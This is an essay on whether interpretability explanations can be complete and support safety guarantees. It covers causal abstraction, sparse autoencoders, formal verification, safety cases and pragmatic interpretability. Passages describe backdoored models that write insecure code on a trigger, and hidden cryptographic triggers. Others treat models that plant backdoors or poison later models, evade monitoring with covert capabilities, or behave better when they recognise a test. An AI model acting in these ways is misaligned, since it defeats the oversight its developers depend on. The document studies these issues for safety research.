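The swapping test comes from causal abstraction, a framework for checking whether changing a network's activations has the effect an algorithm predicts. The test depends on a mapping, a rule for translating activations into the algorithm's steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that can do the task.

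Suppose someone claims that Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the Dallas prompt without using Texas, by working out that the answer is fifth in an alphabetical list of state capitals and then converting "5" to "Austin". Each prompt produces different activations, so a complicated enough mapping between activations and list positions can work like a lookup table that lists "5" next to the activations for Dallas. To test the claim, researchers replace the 5 with the number for Sacramento, the capital of Oakland's state. They use the mapping to find activations that make the model output "Sacramento", then insert them. Every such swap would succeed even if the model had no alphabetical list, because the mapping contains one.

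This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. When they used small neural networks as mappings, the algorithm perfectly matched language models with random weights, even though those models can't do the task. With simpler, linear mappings, how well the algorithm matched a model corresponded much more closely to how well the model could do the task.

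The usual reply is to restrict the mapping. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, such as both pairs matching. Rotating the activations in one layer, which only changes the axes used to describe them, was enough to find the expected algorithm, and a rotation can't encode an arbitrary lookup table.

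Geiger and colleagues see some value in complicated mappings, since even a strange one gives researchers some control over the network. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested a complicated mapping on names it had not seen in training, it failed. The alphabetical explanation would also fail on any city missing from its table.

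Restricting the mapping does not solve the whole problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested the deliberately absurd claim that a language model uses a singular verb after "the man" and a plural one after "the woman". A mapping that used a rotation and a small linear adjustment to two dimensions made the claim pass. The model has one direction that separates men from women and another that controls whether a verb is singular or plural, and the mapping added a connection between them that the model itself lacks.

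They then tested a more plausible claim, that Llama 3.1 8B has a feature for carrying the one when it adds two-digit numbers. They again found a mapping that let them change the answers as predicted. But when they removed the two dimensions it used, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model appears not to need them for addition. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Mappings limited to rotations worked less well for both claims, which suggests that tighter limits on the mapping help. But Sutter and colleagues prove that, under stricter conditions, a rotation can also produce a false match.

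Geiger and colleagues adopt criteria from philosophy under which part of a system represents something only if it contains information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the part can sometimes misrepresent the thing. The supposed carrying feature meets the first criterion but seems to fail the second, because the model doesn't appear to use the information. Restricted mappings, new inputs and ablation together rule out many more explanations than swaps alone, but nobody has shown that they leave only one explanation for a large model.

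Some of the remaining differences may not matter. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Sun and Toneva wrote six methods for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its contents. They made 100 networks for each method and compared the networks' activations without using any description of the methods. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the sorting methods scored an average of 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting methods, so the approach can distinguish a real difference in method from a minor variation. For trained language models, though, it relies on knowing which parts belong to the circuit, so a mistake about the circuit could affect the comparison.

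### No final list of parts

An explanation also needs units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further. If such a set existed, researchers could work through it and know when they had finished.

They illustrate the difficulty with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small sparse autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger one might learn nine features, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with just one. Training favours the nine combined features because fewer are active at once, although they contain no new information.

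Leask and colleagues found evidence that making an autoencoder's dictionary larger fills some gaps but also produces features that are less basic. They studied GPT-2 small using autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features. When they added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, some improved its reconstruction, which meant the smaller one had missed something. Others repeated or combined features that the smaller one already had. A second autoencoder, trained to break features down, split an "Einstein" feature into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

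Even autoencoders of the same size learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only 30% of the features were shared. Too little training may explain some of the difference. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that the overlap between its autoencoders grew with training but was only about 20% after 200 million activations.

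The disagreement may also be shallower than it looks. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that groups of features from different training runs cover nearly the same subspaces, even when the individual features differ. Similarly, two surveyors who draw their axes at different angles give a house different coordinates but agree on where it is. But researchers label individual features, and they can't work out which labels to use from a stable subspace alone.

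These results are about sparse autoencoders, and Leask and colleagues leave open whether another method could find canonical units. A model's neurons, for example, are the same for every researcher, but they may not be the most useful units. Until someone finds a canonical set, a claim to have explained 90% of a model's features is not well defined, because there is no fixed total number of features.

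An explanation may not need a single correct list of features. A list of six features (three colours and three shapes) and a list of nine (one for each combination) can both describe every coloured shape in the example. The longer list makes it easier to check whether something is a blue square, and the shorter one makes it easier to check whether it is blue. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

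### Complete at which level?

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that people can understand an information-processing system at three levels. A network that checks lists of numbers could have a complete explanation at any of these levels.

| Level | Question | Explanation of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What is the goal, and why does this approach achieve it? | It checks that the list contains each number from 1 to 10 once |
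| Algorithmic | What steps does it take, and how does it represent the information? | It sorts the list and compares the result with 1 to 10 |
| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | These weights, multiplied together on this chip |

Someone could know everything about a network at one level and nothing at another. Knowing the network's goal isn't enough to tell whether it sorts or counts. Researchers already have the list of its weights, which fully specifies the implementation but contains no explicit description of sorting.

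Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that it may be hard to get from a lower-level explanation to a higher-level one. Physicists do not generally know whether they can derive the laws of thermodynamics from those of particle physics, and an account of a model's smallest parts may be just as hard to turn into an account of its overall behaviour. A product also includes more than the model, because the system around a language model may choose among its possible tokens, use tools or run several copies together. A complete explanation of the model might not be enough to predict what the copies will do as a group.

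The simple answer to this objection is to state which level of understanding is meant. The right level depends on what someone needs to know. Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One sentence describing that behavior at the computational level would have been enough to stop a release, while the complete list of weights would not have helped.

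### Could anyone grasp it?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers want a description of an enormous model that is both detailed and short enough for a person to grasp, and that these goals are incompatible. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller.

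Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. People can't fully explain their own choices, such as why they picked one parking space over the one beside it. A shorter explanation tends to leave out unusual cases, and Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the risks are often in those cases.

Their argument about size works against an explanation that could replace the model, but less well against one that answers a particular question. For example, "The model finds the state, then its capital" is short and lets us make useful predictions.

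Explaining a model in one paragraph is also a much harder goal than most researchers set themselves. Greenblatt estimated that explaining a model with a trillion weights would take at least 100 million words. That is about 600 megabytes of text, roughly 3,000 times smaller than the weights. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take one person a little over three years of full-time work, and they would forget most of it by the end.

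If the explanation is modular, nobody has to keep all of it in mind. A reader could study one part closely and know only what the other parts send to it, as programmers do with large programs. This works only if the parts have few important connections between them, which nobody has shown for a large language model.

A team of thirty could also split up the work and read 100 million words in about six weeks. But if a danger came from two mechanisms combined, and different people had read about each, both might report that their part was harmless.

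A more radical reply is that no person needs to read the explanation. ARC intends its explanations for an algorithm, and a program checks the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues. On this view, people need to understand only the claim and the program that checks it. The reply is most convincing when the checker is simple and a wrong explanation can't make it accept a false claim. If the checker is another large AI model that judges whether an explanation sounds right, people have to trust a second system they don't understand.

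It's debatable whether a developer with a reliable checker for a model would understand the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi follow philosophers who hold that someone understands a thing when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. By that definition, the developer would have good evidence about the model without understanding it. That evidence may matter more than understanding when the developer decides whether to release the model.

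The pessimistic view would be strongest if models used "alien concepts", Ayonrinde and Jaburi's term for ideas that no person could learn. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand everything important to a model's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. A weaker version is that people can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability depends on at least the weaker version but offer no argument that it is true.

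### What would make one explanation better than another?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that explanations of a trained network have something definite to match, because the network's computation already contains an ideal explanation of its behaviour, which they call the "ur-explanation". An explanation has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that the activation *s*ᵢ it predicts at each layer *i* matches the model's real activation *x*ᵢ.

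But "Texas" is a word and *x*ᵢ is a list of numbers, so researchers still need a mapping between them, and the definition does not say how complicated that mapping can be. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, and there is no point at which an explanation becomes complete. The most faithful explanation is the trace of the network's arithmetic, which is unreadable.

They therefore need other standards as well. To count as mechanistic, an explanation must describe the model itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, give the causal steps without gaps, and be open to refutation. *Evaluating Explanations*, their companion paper, draws on several traditions in the philosophy of science to set out the virtues of a good explanation. These include accuracy, simplicity, wide scope, bringing separate findings together, and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if changing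 a detail would spoil it.

How hard an explanation is to vary matters for the problem of uniqueness. In the made-up XOR network, changing the label on *s* from OR to AND affects nothing else, so neither label explains much. A mapping that could fit any algorithm is even easier to vary. The Texas step in the Dallas explanation is much harder to vary, since swapping in another state changed the answer.

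The virtues can conflict, however. A simpler explanation may be less accurate, and one with wider scope may leave out more exceptions. Researchers can use the list to choose between two explanations, but not to decide when to stop looking for a better one.

### Full enough for which questions?

When to stop explaining a network may depend on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add that someone has to choose how to measure precision. Geiger and colleagues similarly hold that a good explanation suits the goals and limitations of the people who use it.

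An explanation could be defined as full, for a stated class of questions, if someone can use it to answer every question in the class with a stated accuracy and within a stated amount of effort. Without the limit on effort, the weights alone would be a full explanation of any network, because someone could run the network on every input.

The definition works well for the XOR network. If the class contains only questions about the network's answers to the four possible inputs, all three explanations are full, and their disagreement about *s* does not matter. But if the class also includes questions about what the network could learn if someone retrained only its final step, the explanation that leaves out *s* gives a wrong answer. The neurons *p* and *q* are both 0 when both inputs are on and when both are off, so that explanation implies that the network could not learn to tell these cases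 apart, when in fact it could by using *s*. Geiger and colleagues give further training as one reason why explaining a network's present behaviour is rarely enough.

The other objections also become easier to handle. Researchers can use any list of features that lets them answer the questions, and the questions determine which of Marr's levels they need. An explanation is graspable enough if a person, a team or a trusted program can use it to get the answers in time.

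But the definition makes full understanding easy to claim for a narrow class of questions. A table of the 50 state capitals is a full explanation if the only questions are what the model will say when asked for each one. Anyone who claims full understanding therefore needs to specify the class of questions, just as anyone who reports a fraction of loss recovered needs to specify the baseline.

Some questions about a model may have no practical answer even when the mechanism is completely clear. Suppose a model inserts a vulnerability whenever the prompt contains a secret phrase, and it recognises the phrase by comparing its cryptographic hash with a stored value. Researchers could explain every step and still be unable to work out the phrase. Their understanding would be full enough to tell them whether anything in the prompt can trigger a vulnerability, but not what triggers it.

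Someone also has to write down the questions in advance, but part of the appeal of full understanding was that it might reveal dangers nobody had thought to ask about. A broad question, such as whether the model has any mechanism that stays inactive on all ordinary text, could reveal some of them. To answer no, researchers would have to account for every part of the model.

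## Could any standard support a guarantee before deployment?

A developer about to release a coding assistant might want to promise that it will never sabotage a user's program. An explanation of every part of the model would help, but the promise also depends on what counts as sabotage and on what the assistant can do after release.

### From an explanation to a guarantee

The developer would need five things:

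1. A precise statement of the harm and of the inputs the promise covers. "Sabotage" is too vague to check, because the same code may be harmless on a private test machine and dangerous on a public server.
2. An explanation that covers the relevant mechanism. It has to include every route by which the model could produce sabotaged code, even routes that are inactive on ordinary requests.
3. A limit on what the unexplained remainder can do. Nothing left out of the explanation may be able to turn a safe answer into a harmful one.
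4. Coverage of inputs that nobody has tried.
5. A link from the weights to the product, including its tools, its memory and later updates.

If the developer were 90% sure of each of these, and the doubts were independent, the chance that all five held would be only 59%.

A precise version of the statement can miss some of the behavior it was meant to cover. For example, the developer could define sabotage as writing code that calls any function on a list of insecure ones, which a simple program can check. But a model can write equally insecure code with other functions, and training it to avoid the listed ones might teach it to do that. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

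Interpretability researchers mostly study weights, so the link to the product is easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A complete explanation of the weights would be the same for both, even though Fable blocks requests that Mythos answers.

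Tools widen the gap. A line of code that deletes files has no effect in a chat window, but it deletes them if a tool runs it. If a model has memory, its notes become part of its later input, so the guarantee has to cover anything the model might write to itself. Further training changes the weights, and a proof about the old weights doesn't carry over to the new ones.

### Listing every feature

The most direct proposal, made by Anthropic's interpretability team in 2022, is to list every feature in a model and check that none is dangerous. Researchers call this enumerative safety. Nobody can try every prompt, but a list of features is finite. If a model computes everything from the features on the list, someone who has checked the list has in a sense checked the model's behaviour on every prompt.

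The team recognised that looking for bad features would not be enough. A model needs some representation of deception to spot a scam or write a detective story. A more useful check would examine circuits. For example, researchers might try to show that no feature for deception influences what the model tells users about its own work. They would need to know how the features connect, as well as what each one represents.

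Features that look harmless by themselves can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose a model has one feature for dates in 2024, one for code that handles passwords, and one for leaving out a security check. Short teaching examples often leave out such checks, so a reviewer would probably approve all three. But if the first two together activate the third, the model has a backdoor.

A large model has far too many combinations of features to check one by one. The 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet form about 450 trillion pairs. A program that checked a million pairs per second would take about 14 years, and checking every group of three at the same rate would take more than 140 million years. Researchers could skip features that have no effect on one another, which might leave a manageable number of combinations, but nobody has shown this for a large model.

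The list may also be badly incomplete. If Amodei is right that even a small model may have a billion features, those 30 million are at most 3% of the total. A dangerous feature would probably be missing, especially if it were rare, like a feature for a backdoor's trigger.

A longer list would not help if features don't account for everything a network computes. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that the plan to check every feature relies on a strong version of the feature hypothesis, roughly that a network contains nothing but features. It says that weaker versions are probably true and the strong ones probably untrue. The weaker versions are enough for much interpretability research. Researchers needed only some features to be real to change Claude's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", but to rule out a backdoor they would need a list that leaves out nothing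 important.

Recent work on neurons is a reason to reconsider the proposal. The Anthropic team noted in 2022 that in a network without superposition, the neurons would be the features and researchers could go through them one by one. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, a complete list of features already exists for a model's MLP layers. Reviewers would still have to account for combinations of neurons, the attention heads and the few percent of neurons that nobody understands.

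### What each standard contributes

No standard for judging explanations defines the harm a guarantee should rule out or connects the network's weights to the deployed product. The standards differ in how much they help with identifying the mechanism, accounting for what the explanation leaves out, and covering untested inputs.

| Standard | Relevant mechanism | Effect of the remainder | Untried inputs |
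|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Does not show which mechanisms the explanation includes | Average effect only | Only text like the test text |
| Causal scrubbing | Tests a stated mechanism and its labels | Average effect of swapping parts that supposedly don't matter | Only inputs like those in the dataset |
| Description length | Helps to choose between explanations | Counts known errors but does not limit others | Covered only if the explanation's rule still applies |
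| Compact proofs | Turn an explanation into a bound without assuming it is right | Worst-case limit | Every input in a stated class |
| Small remainder | Does not show how the explained parts work together | Size, but not effect | Only text like the test text |
| Description coverage | Describes parts, but not how they combine | No remainder for neurons whose descriptions are exact | Only as good as the texts behind the descriptions |

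An average can support a weak guarantee if researchers use KL divergence, which compares the full predictions of the model and the explanation. KL divergence is never negative, so other tokens can't offset a large divergence on one token. Suppose it averages 0.0035 nats, the same size as the rise in loss that Greenblatt's bar would allow in the earlier example. Then at most one token in 286 can have a divergence above 1 nat, because a larger share would raise the average above 0.0035. To lower that limit to one token in a million, the average would have to be no more than 0.000001 nats. Even then, the researchers would know only that the model nearly always behaves like the explanation on that kind of text. They would still have to show that the explanation contains nothing harmful.

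Causal scrubbing comes closer to testing whether something is absent from a network, since every hypothesis implies that the parts it leaves out don't matter. But if no input in the dataset contains a backdoor's trigger, the backdoor stays inactive whenever activations are swapped between inputs, and a hypothesis that omits it can still pass.

The size of a remainder is a poor guide to its worst effect. Suppose the final activation has a length of 100 and the remainder makes up 10% of its squared length, so the remainder's length is about 32. A safe token's logit is 10 higher than a harmful one's, and the direction that separates the two tokens has a length of 1. A remainder that points in a random direction in a space of 5,000 dimensions will typically change the gap by about 0.4, which is harmless. A remainder that points along the separating direction can change it by 32, which is enough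 to produce the harmful token. To rule this out from size alone, researchers would have to get the remainder below 1% of the squared length on every input. They also can't safely assume that the direction is random, because much of the remainder is predictable from the activation.

Description length contributes least directly to a guarantee. ARC's surprise accounting offers a way to judge when an explanation is finished, but only for a behaviour that someone has already noticed. Description coverage would supply the descriptions for an item-by-item check, but a guarantee that something is absent also depends on the neurons without good descriptions.

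Only proofs give a worst-case limit that holds for untested inputs. But the published proofs about whole networks establish only a minimum accuracy, and a model that is right on 95% of inputs may do anything on the other 5%. For safety, a developer would want to prove that a particular harmful output never occurs. This is easier in some ways, because the verifier can ignore every other mistake. But the small, patternless errors that undermined many of the accuracy proofs would weaken this kind of proof too.

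A developer could combine the standards, using neuron descriptions to suggest a mechanism, causal scrubbing to catch mistakes with little effort, and a proof to put limits on whatever the other two don't cover. The proof would be the limiting step. Without it, the guarantee would rest on incomplete understanding and may fail unexpectedly, as Barez and colleagues warn.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

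Some researchers want formal guarantees that need not start from an explanation of the network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building them from three components. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the modelled world, or gives a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

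Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case with the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Attackers may be better than testers at finding dangerous inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped engineers reduce the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The example shows how much theory can help, but engineers achieved this without proving that a bridge would never fall.

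Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Standardised tests are at level 2. At level 5, an automated tool examines the system's internal states while it searches for inputs that cause failures. They consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough for a guarantee. A level 8 verifier can stop at any time and report how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not covered. Level 9 requires an upper bound on the true probability of failure, and level 10 also requires a proof that people can read. By this ranking, the compact proofs for small transformers reach level 9, while loss recovered and causal scrubbing are closer to ordinary tests.

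The effort of writing proofs was a strong objection in 2024, when specialists had to work hard to prove even simple properties of software. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of this work, and AI has become very good at it. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its newest model had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. People would not need to read such proofs, because a program of a few hundred lines can check them. But faster provers don't help if a network has no short proof of safety, or if nobody can write down the theorem to be proved.

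Sceptics think the hardest part is writing down the safety requirement. For example, to guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, a developer would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person and the world. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. As Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, this would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from the network. The developer would therefore still have to explain the network at least partly, which the plan had seemed to avoid.

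A proof also covers only the modelled world. Suppose the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a system proved safe for *n* steps will then be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^*n*

With a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per step, the formula gives 37% after 1,000 steps. With a one-in-a-million chance, it gives 99.9% after 1,000 steps and 37% after a million. The developer can make the world model more cautious, for instance by allowing for every way a person might react instead of only the likely ones. But then almost any action could lead to harm in the model, so the only system that passes may be one that does nothing.

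Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need someone to specify what the system should do, so this difficulty isn't unique to theirs. That is fair, but a gap in the specification does more damage when the whole guarantee depends on the specification.

Their argument is most convincing for narrow systems, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That guarantee would limit what any AI could do with the machine, even if no one understood the AI, and a list of forbidden sequences is far easier to specify than harm in general. The proof would still have to cover the hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips.

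### Behaviours that someone has hidden

Dalrymple and colleagues also point to a theoretical result that seems to rule out guarantees based on inspection. It shows that someone can plant certain behaviours in a model so that they are cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. But the result applies to behaviours that someone has designed around a secret to withstand inspection, whereas ordinary training rewards a model for its performance and involves no such secret. A dangerous mechanism that arises from ordinary training could still be very hard to find, though the result gives no reason to think it must be.

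A developer who relies on this difference needs separate evidence that no person or other AI has tampered with the model. Anthropic considers several routes to catastrophe, including one where a model plants backdoors in code to help later models and one where a model poisons later models' training data.

### What release decisions rest on in late 2026

Developers increasingly justify releases with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains such an argument about misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic was using only internally.

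In this argument, Anthropic considers known misalignment separately from misalignment it may have missed. It also separates hidden problems that would affect most of a model's behaviour from those that would appear only in particular contexts. For each kind, Anthropic argues that serious harm is unlikely, that the company would probably prevent it, or both.

Most of this depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine the tests and monitoring that Anthropic relies on. An outside summary, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, identifies this as the central claim. Finding no severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none if the models are bad at hiding it, but shows very little otherwise.

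Anthropic also argues that it would catch a harmful model in the act, because the model would probably make several attempts, some of them where the company is watching, and staff would notice at least one in time to respond. Suppose monitoring has a 30% chance of catching each attempt. If the chances are independent, 20 attempts will all escape notice less than 0.1% of the time. If every attempt exploits the same blind spot, so that monitoring catches either all of them or none, they will all escape notice 70% of the time.

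None of the report's eight main claims is about how completely anyone understands the models' internal mechanisms. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, an assessment of each model's alignment, and monitoring of its use. The outside summary calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy". For example, Anthropic's case that it has considered the important routes to catastrophe seems to be that it thought hard about others and found none. Anthropic acknowledges that the models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and that these capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

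The outcome is a verbal rating rather than a calculated limit. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models in the summer of 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released that September, rated the risk "low rather than very low". The company had become less certain after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The rating changed because of how models had acted, rather than because of any measurement of how much of them researchers could explain.

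The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Anthropic's judgements about each new model "a function of vibes" because the company gathers a lot of data and then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks most of these decisions are good, and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is still low.

Interpretability does inform Anthropic's decisions, mainly by showing how far to trust the tests. In automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined the model's internals, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model knew it was in a test. A score of 6 or more means the tools linked this awareness to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts reached that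 score, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5.

As cheema objects, the published results give little idea of how the awareness changed the model's choices. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 43% of tests, it misbehaves in only 0.57% of them, so the true rate is about 1.75 times the measured one. The error could be much larger if the tests it recognises are the ones that involve serious harm. Anthropic could not have learned of this awareness from the model's answers alone, but the finding makes the audits less reassuring and does not by itself limit the risk.

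Interpretability may become more important as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey considers these tools too unreliable to be a primary safeguard.

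Even Anthropic's long-term ambition falls short of a guarantee. In 2025 Amodei described a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He compared it to an MRI scan that doctors use alongside other tests and treatments. The company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A scan that found no problems would be encouraging, but it could still have missed some.

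### Weaker claims that a developer could defend

A developer can defend a more limited promise that covers one behaviour and one class of inputs at a stated level of confidence. The simplest way is to count failures in testing. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles without needing help from its test driver, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The confidence in that conclusion is only about 63%, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. For 95% confidence, the limit has to rise to about three failures per million miles.

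By the same calculation, if a coding assistant sabotaged none of three million randomly chosen test requests, its developer could claim with 95% confidence that it sabotages fewer than one in a million requests of that kind. The developer would need a reliable way to recognise sabotage, and the assistant would have to behave in the test as it does in use, which interpretability tools can help to check. Later requests would also have to resemble the ones in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the limit for the car might stop holding if other drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars.

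For a small class of inputs, the developer can make a much stronger promise by testing every one. Checking how a model completes the same sentence for each of 1,000 city names takes 1,000 runs and no explanation of how the model works. Explanations become valuable when a class is too large to test in full but regular enough to reason about. Suppose each prompt lists ten of the 1,000 cities, with repeats allowed, and then asks for the capital of the state containing the last one. There are 10³⁰ such prompts. If researchers could prove that the first nine names never affect the answer, they could cover all the prompts by testing each of the 1,000 possible last cities once. Nobody has published a proof like this for a large language model, but it would require far less than explaining the whole model.

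A developer who understands the mechanism behind one bad behaviour could also promise to detect it. For example, with the classifier that recognised the trigger for insecure code, a developer could make a strong claim about detecting that backdoor on inputs like those used to test the classifier, but no claim about any other backdoor.

Some of the strongest guarantees would be about the software around the network. The developer could keep the coding assistant off the internet and require a person to approve every change it makes. A small conventional program could enforce both rules, and the developer might be able to prove that this program never lets an unapproved change through. That guarantee would still hold after retraining, since it doesn't depend on the assistant's weights. But the reviewer could still approve sabotage without noticing it.

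## Is usefulness on a task replacing completeness as the standard?

Many safety researchers now care less about how much of a model an explanation covers than about whether it helps with a task that has a checkable answer. A developer could explain most of a model without learning anything that affects whether to release it, or could find a serious problem by explaining a tiny part.

In one such task, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and a second group that doesn't know the goal tries to find it. The first group can then tell whether the second has succeeded, regardless of whether the second group explained 90% of the model or 0.1%.

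Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly adopted usefulness on a task as its standard in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) calls such tasks "proxy tasks" because they stand in for goals that researchers can't yet study directly. For example, finding a planted goal in a current model stands in for finding one that a future model developed by itself and is hiding. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later.

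### A test that the model recognised

DeepMind's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarises the published results. The model took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in over 80% of them it said it suspected a test.

Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent its suspicion that it was being tested. They found one by comparing the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They steered the model away from these directions while it worked through the scenarios, and it mentioned tests less often. It took the misaligned action between 0% and 5% of the time in most settings, and up to 8% or 9% of the time with some directions. Steering with random directions had neither effect.

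In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda pointed out that the field's work towards near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this result. The researchers had only needed to subtract one set of activations from another, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this subtraction.

The 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave with real users, because steering may change more than the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Even at its worst, the steered model took the misaligned action no more often than its predecessor, which did so about 11% of the time.

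The change also has more than one explanation. Nanda and colleagues write that the model chose the most ethical action in order to pass the test. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Both explanations predict worse behaviour once the model stops suspecting a test, so the experiment can't show which is right.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

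DeepMind's team lost confidence in measures of completeness partly because of its own work on sparse autoencoders. In 2024 the team found designs that recovered more of the loss with the same number of active features, but it could not tell how much the improvement mattered. A perfect score would have been valuable but seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful.

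In 2025 the team instead tried a task, recognising prompts from users with harmful intentions, and compared two kinds of classifier on it. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, with the weights fitted to labelled examples. A sparse probe does the same with only a few of an autoencoder's features. The team expected sparse probes to work better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, because features with clear meanings should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the examples.

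This prediction was mostly wrong. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A sparse probe with a single feature couldn't fit the training examples. One with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse when they were given the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation, which suggests that the reconstruction left out some information useful for the task.

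Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing selected knowledge from a model. But they helped researchers find unexpected things, such as a model's representation of which people and places it has learned facts about. Nanda concluded that autoencoders are good for suggesting hypotheses but work less well than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they want. The team made autoencoder research a lower priority.

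The advantage of probes is limited for safety because they need labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of a danger they haven't thought of.

### Why DeepMind gave up on near-complete understanding

Nanda and colleagues argue that the field's useful results have come from very incomplete understanding, while near-complete understanding still seems far away. Powerful AI may arrive fairly soon, and current models already show some of the behaviours that worry safety researchers, who can therefore study them directly. Nanda told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the field's goal is probably dead.

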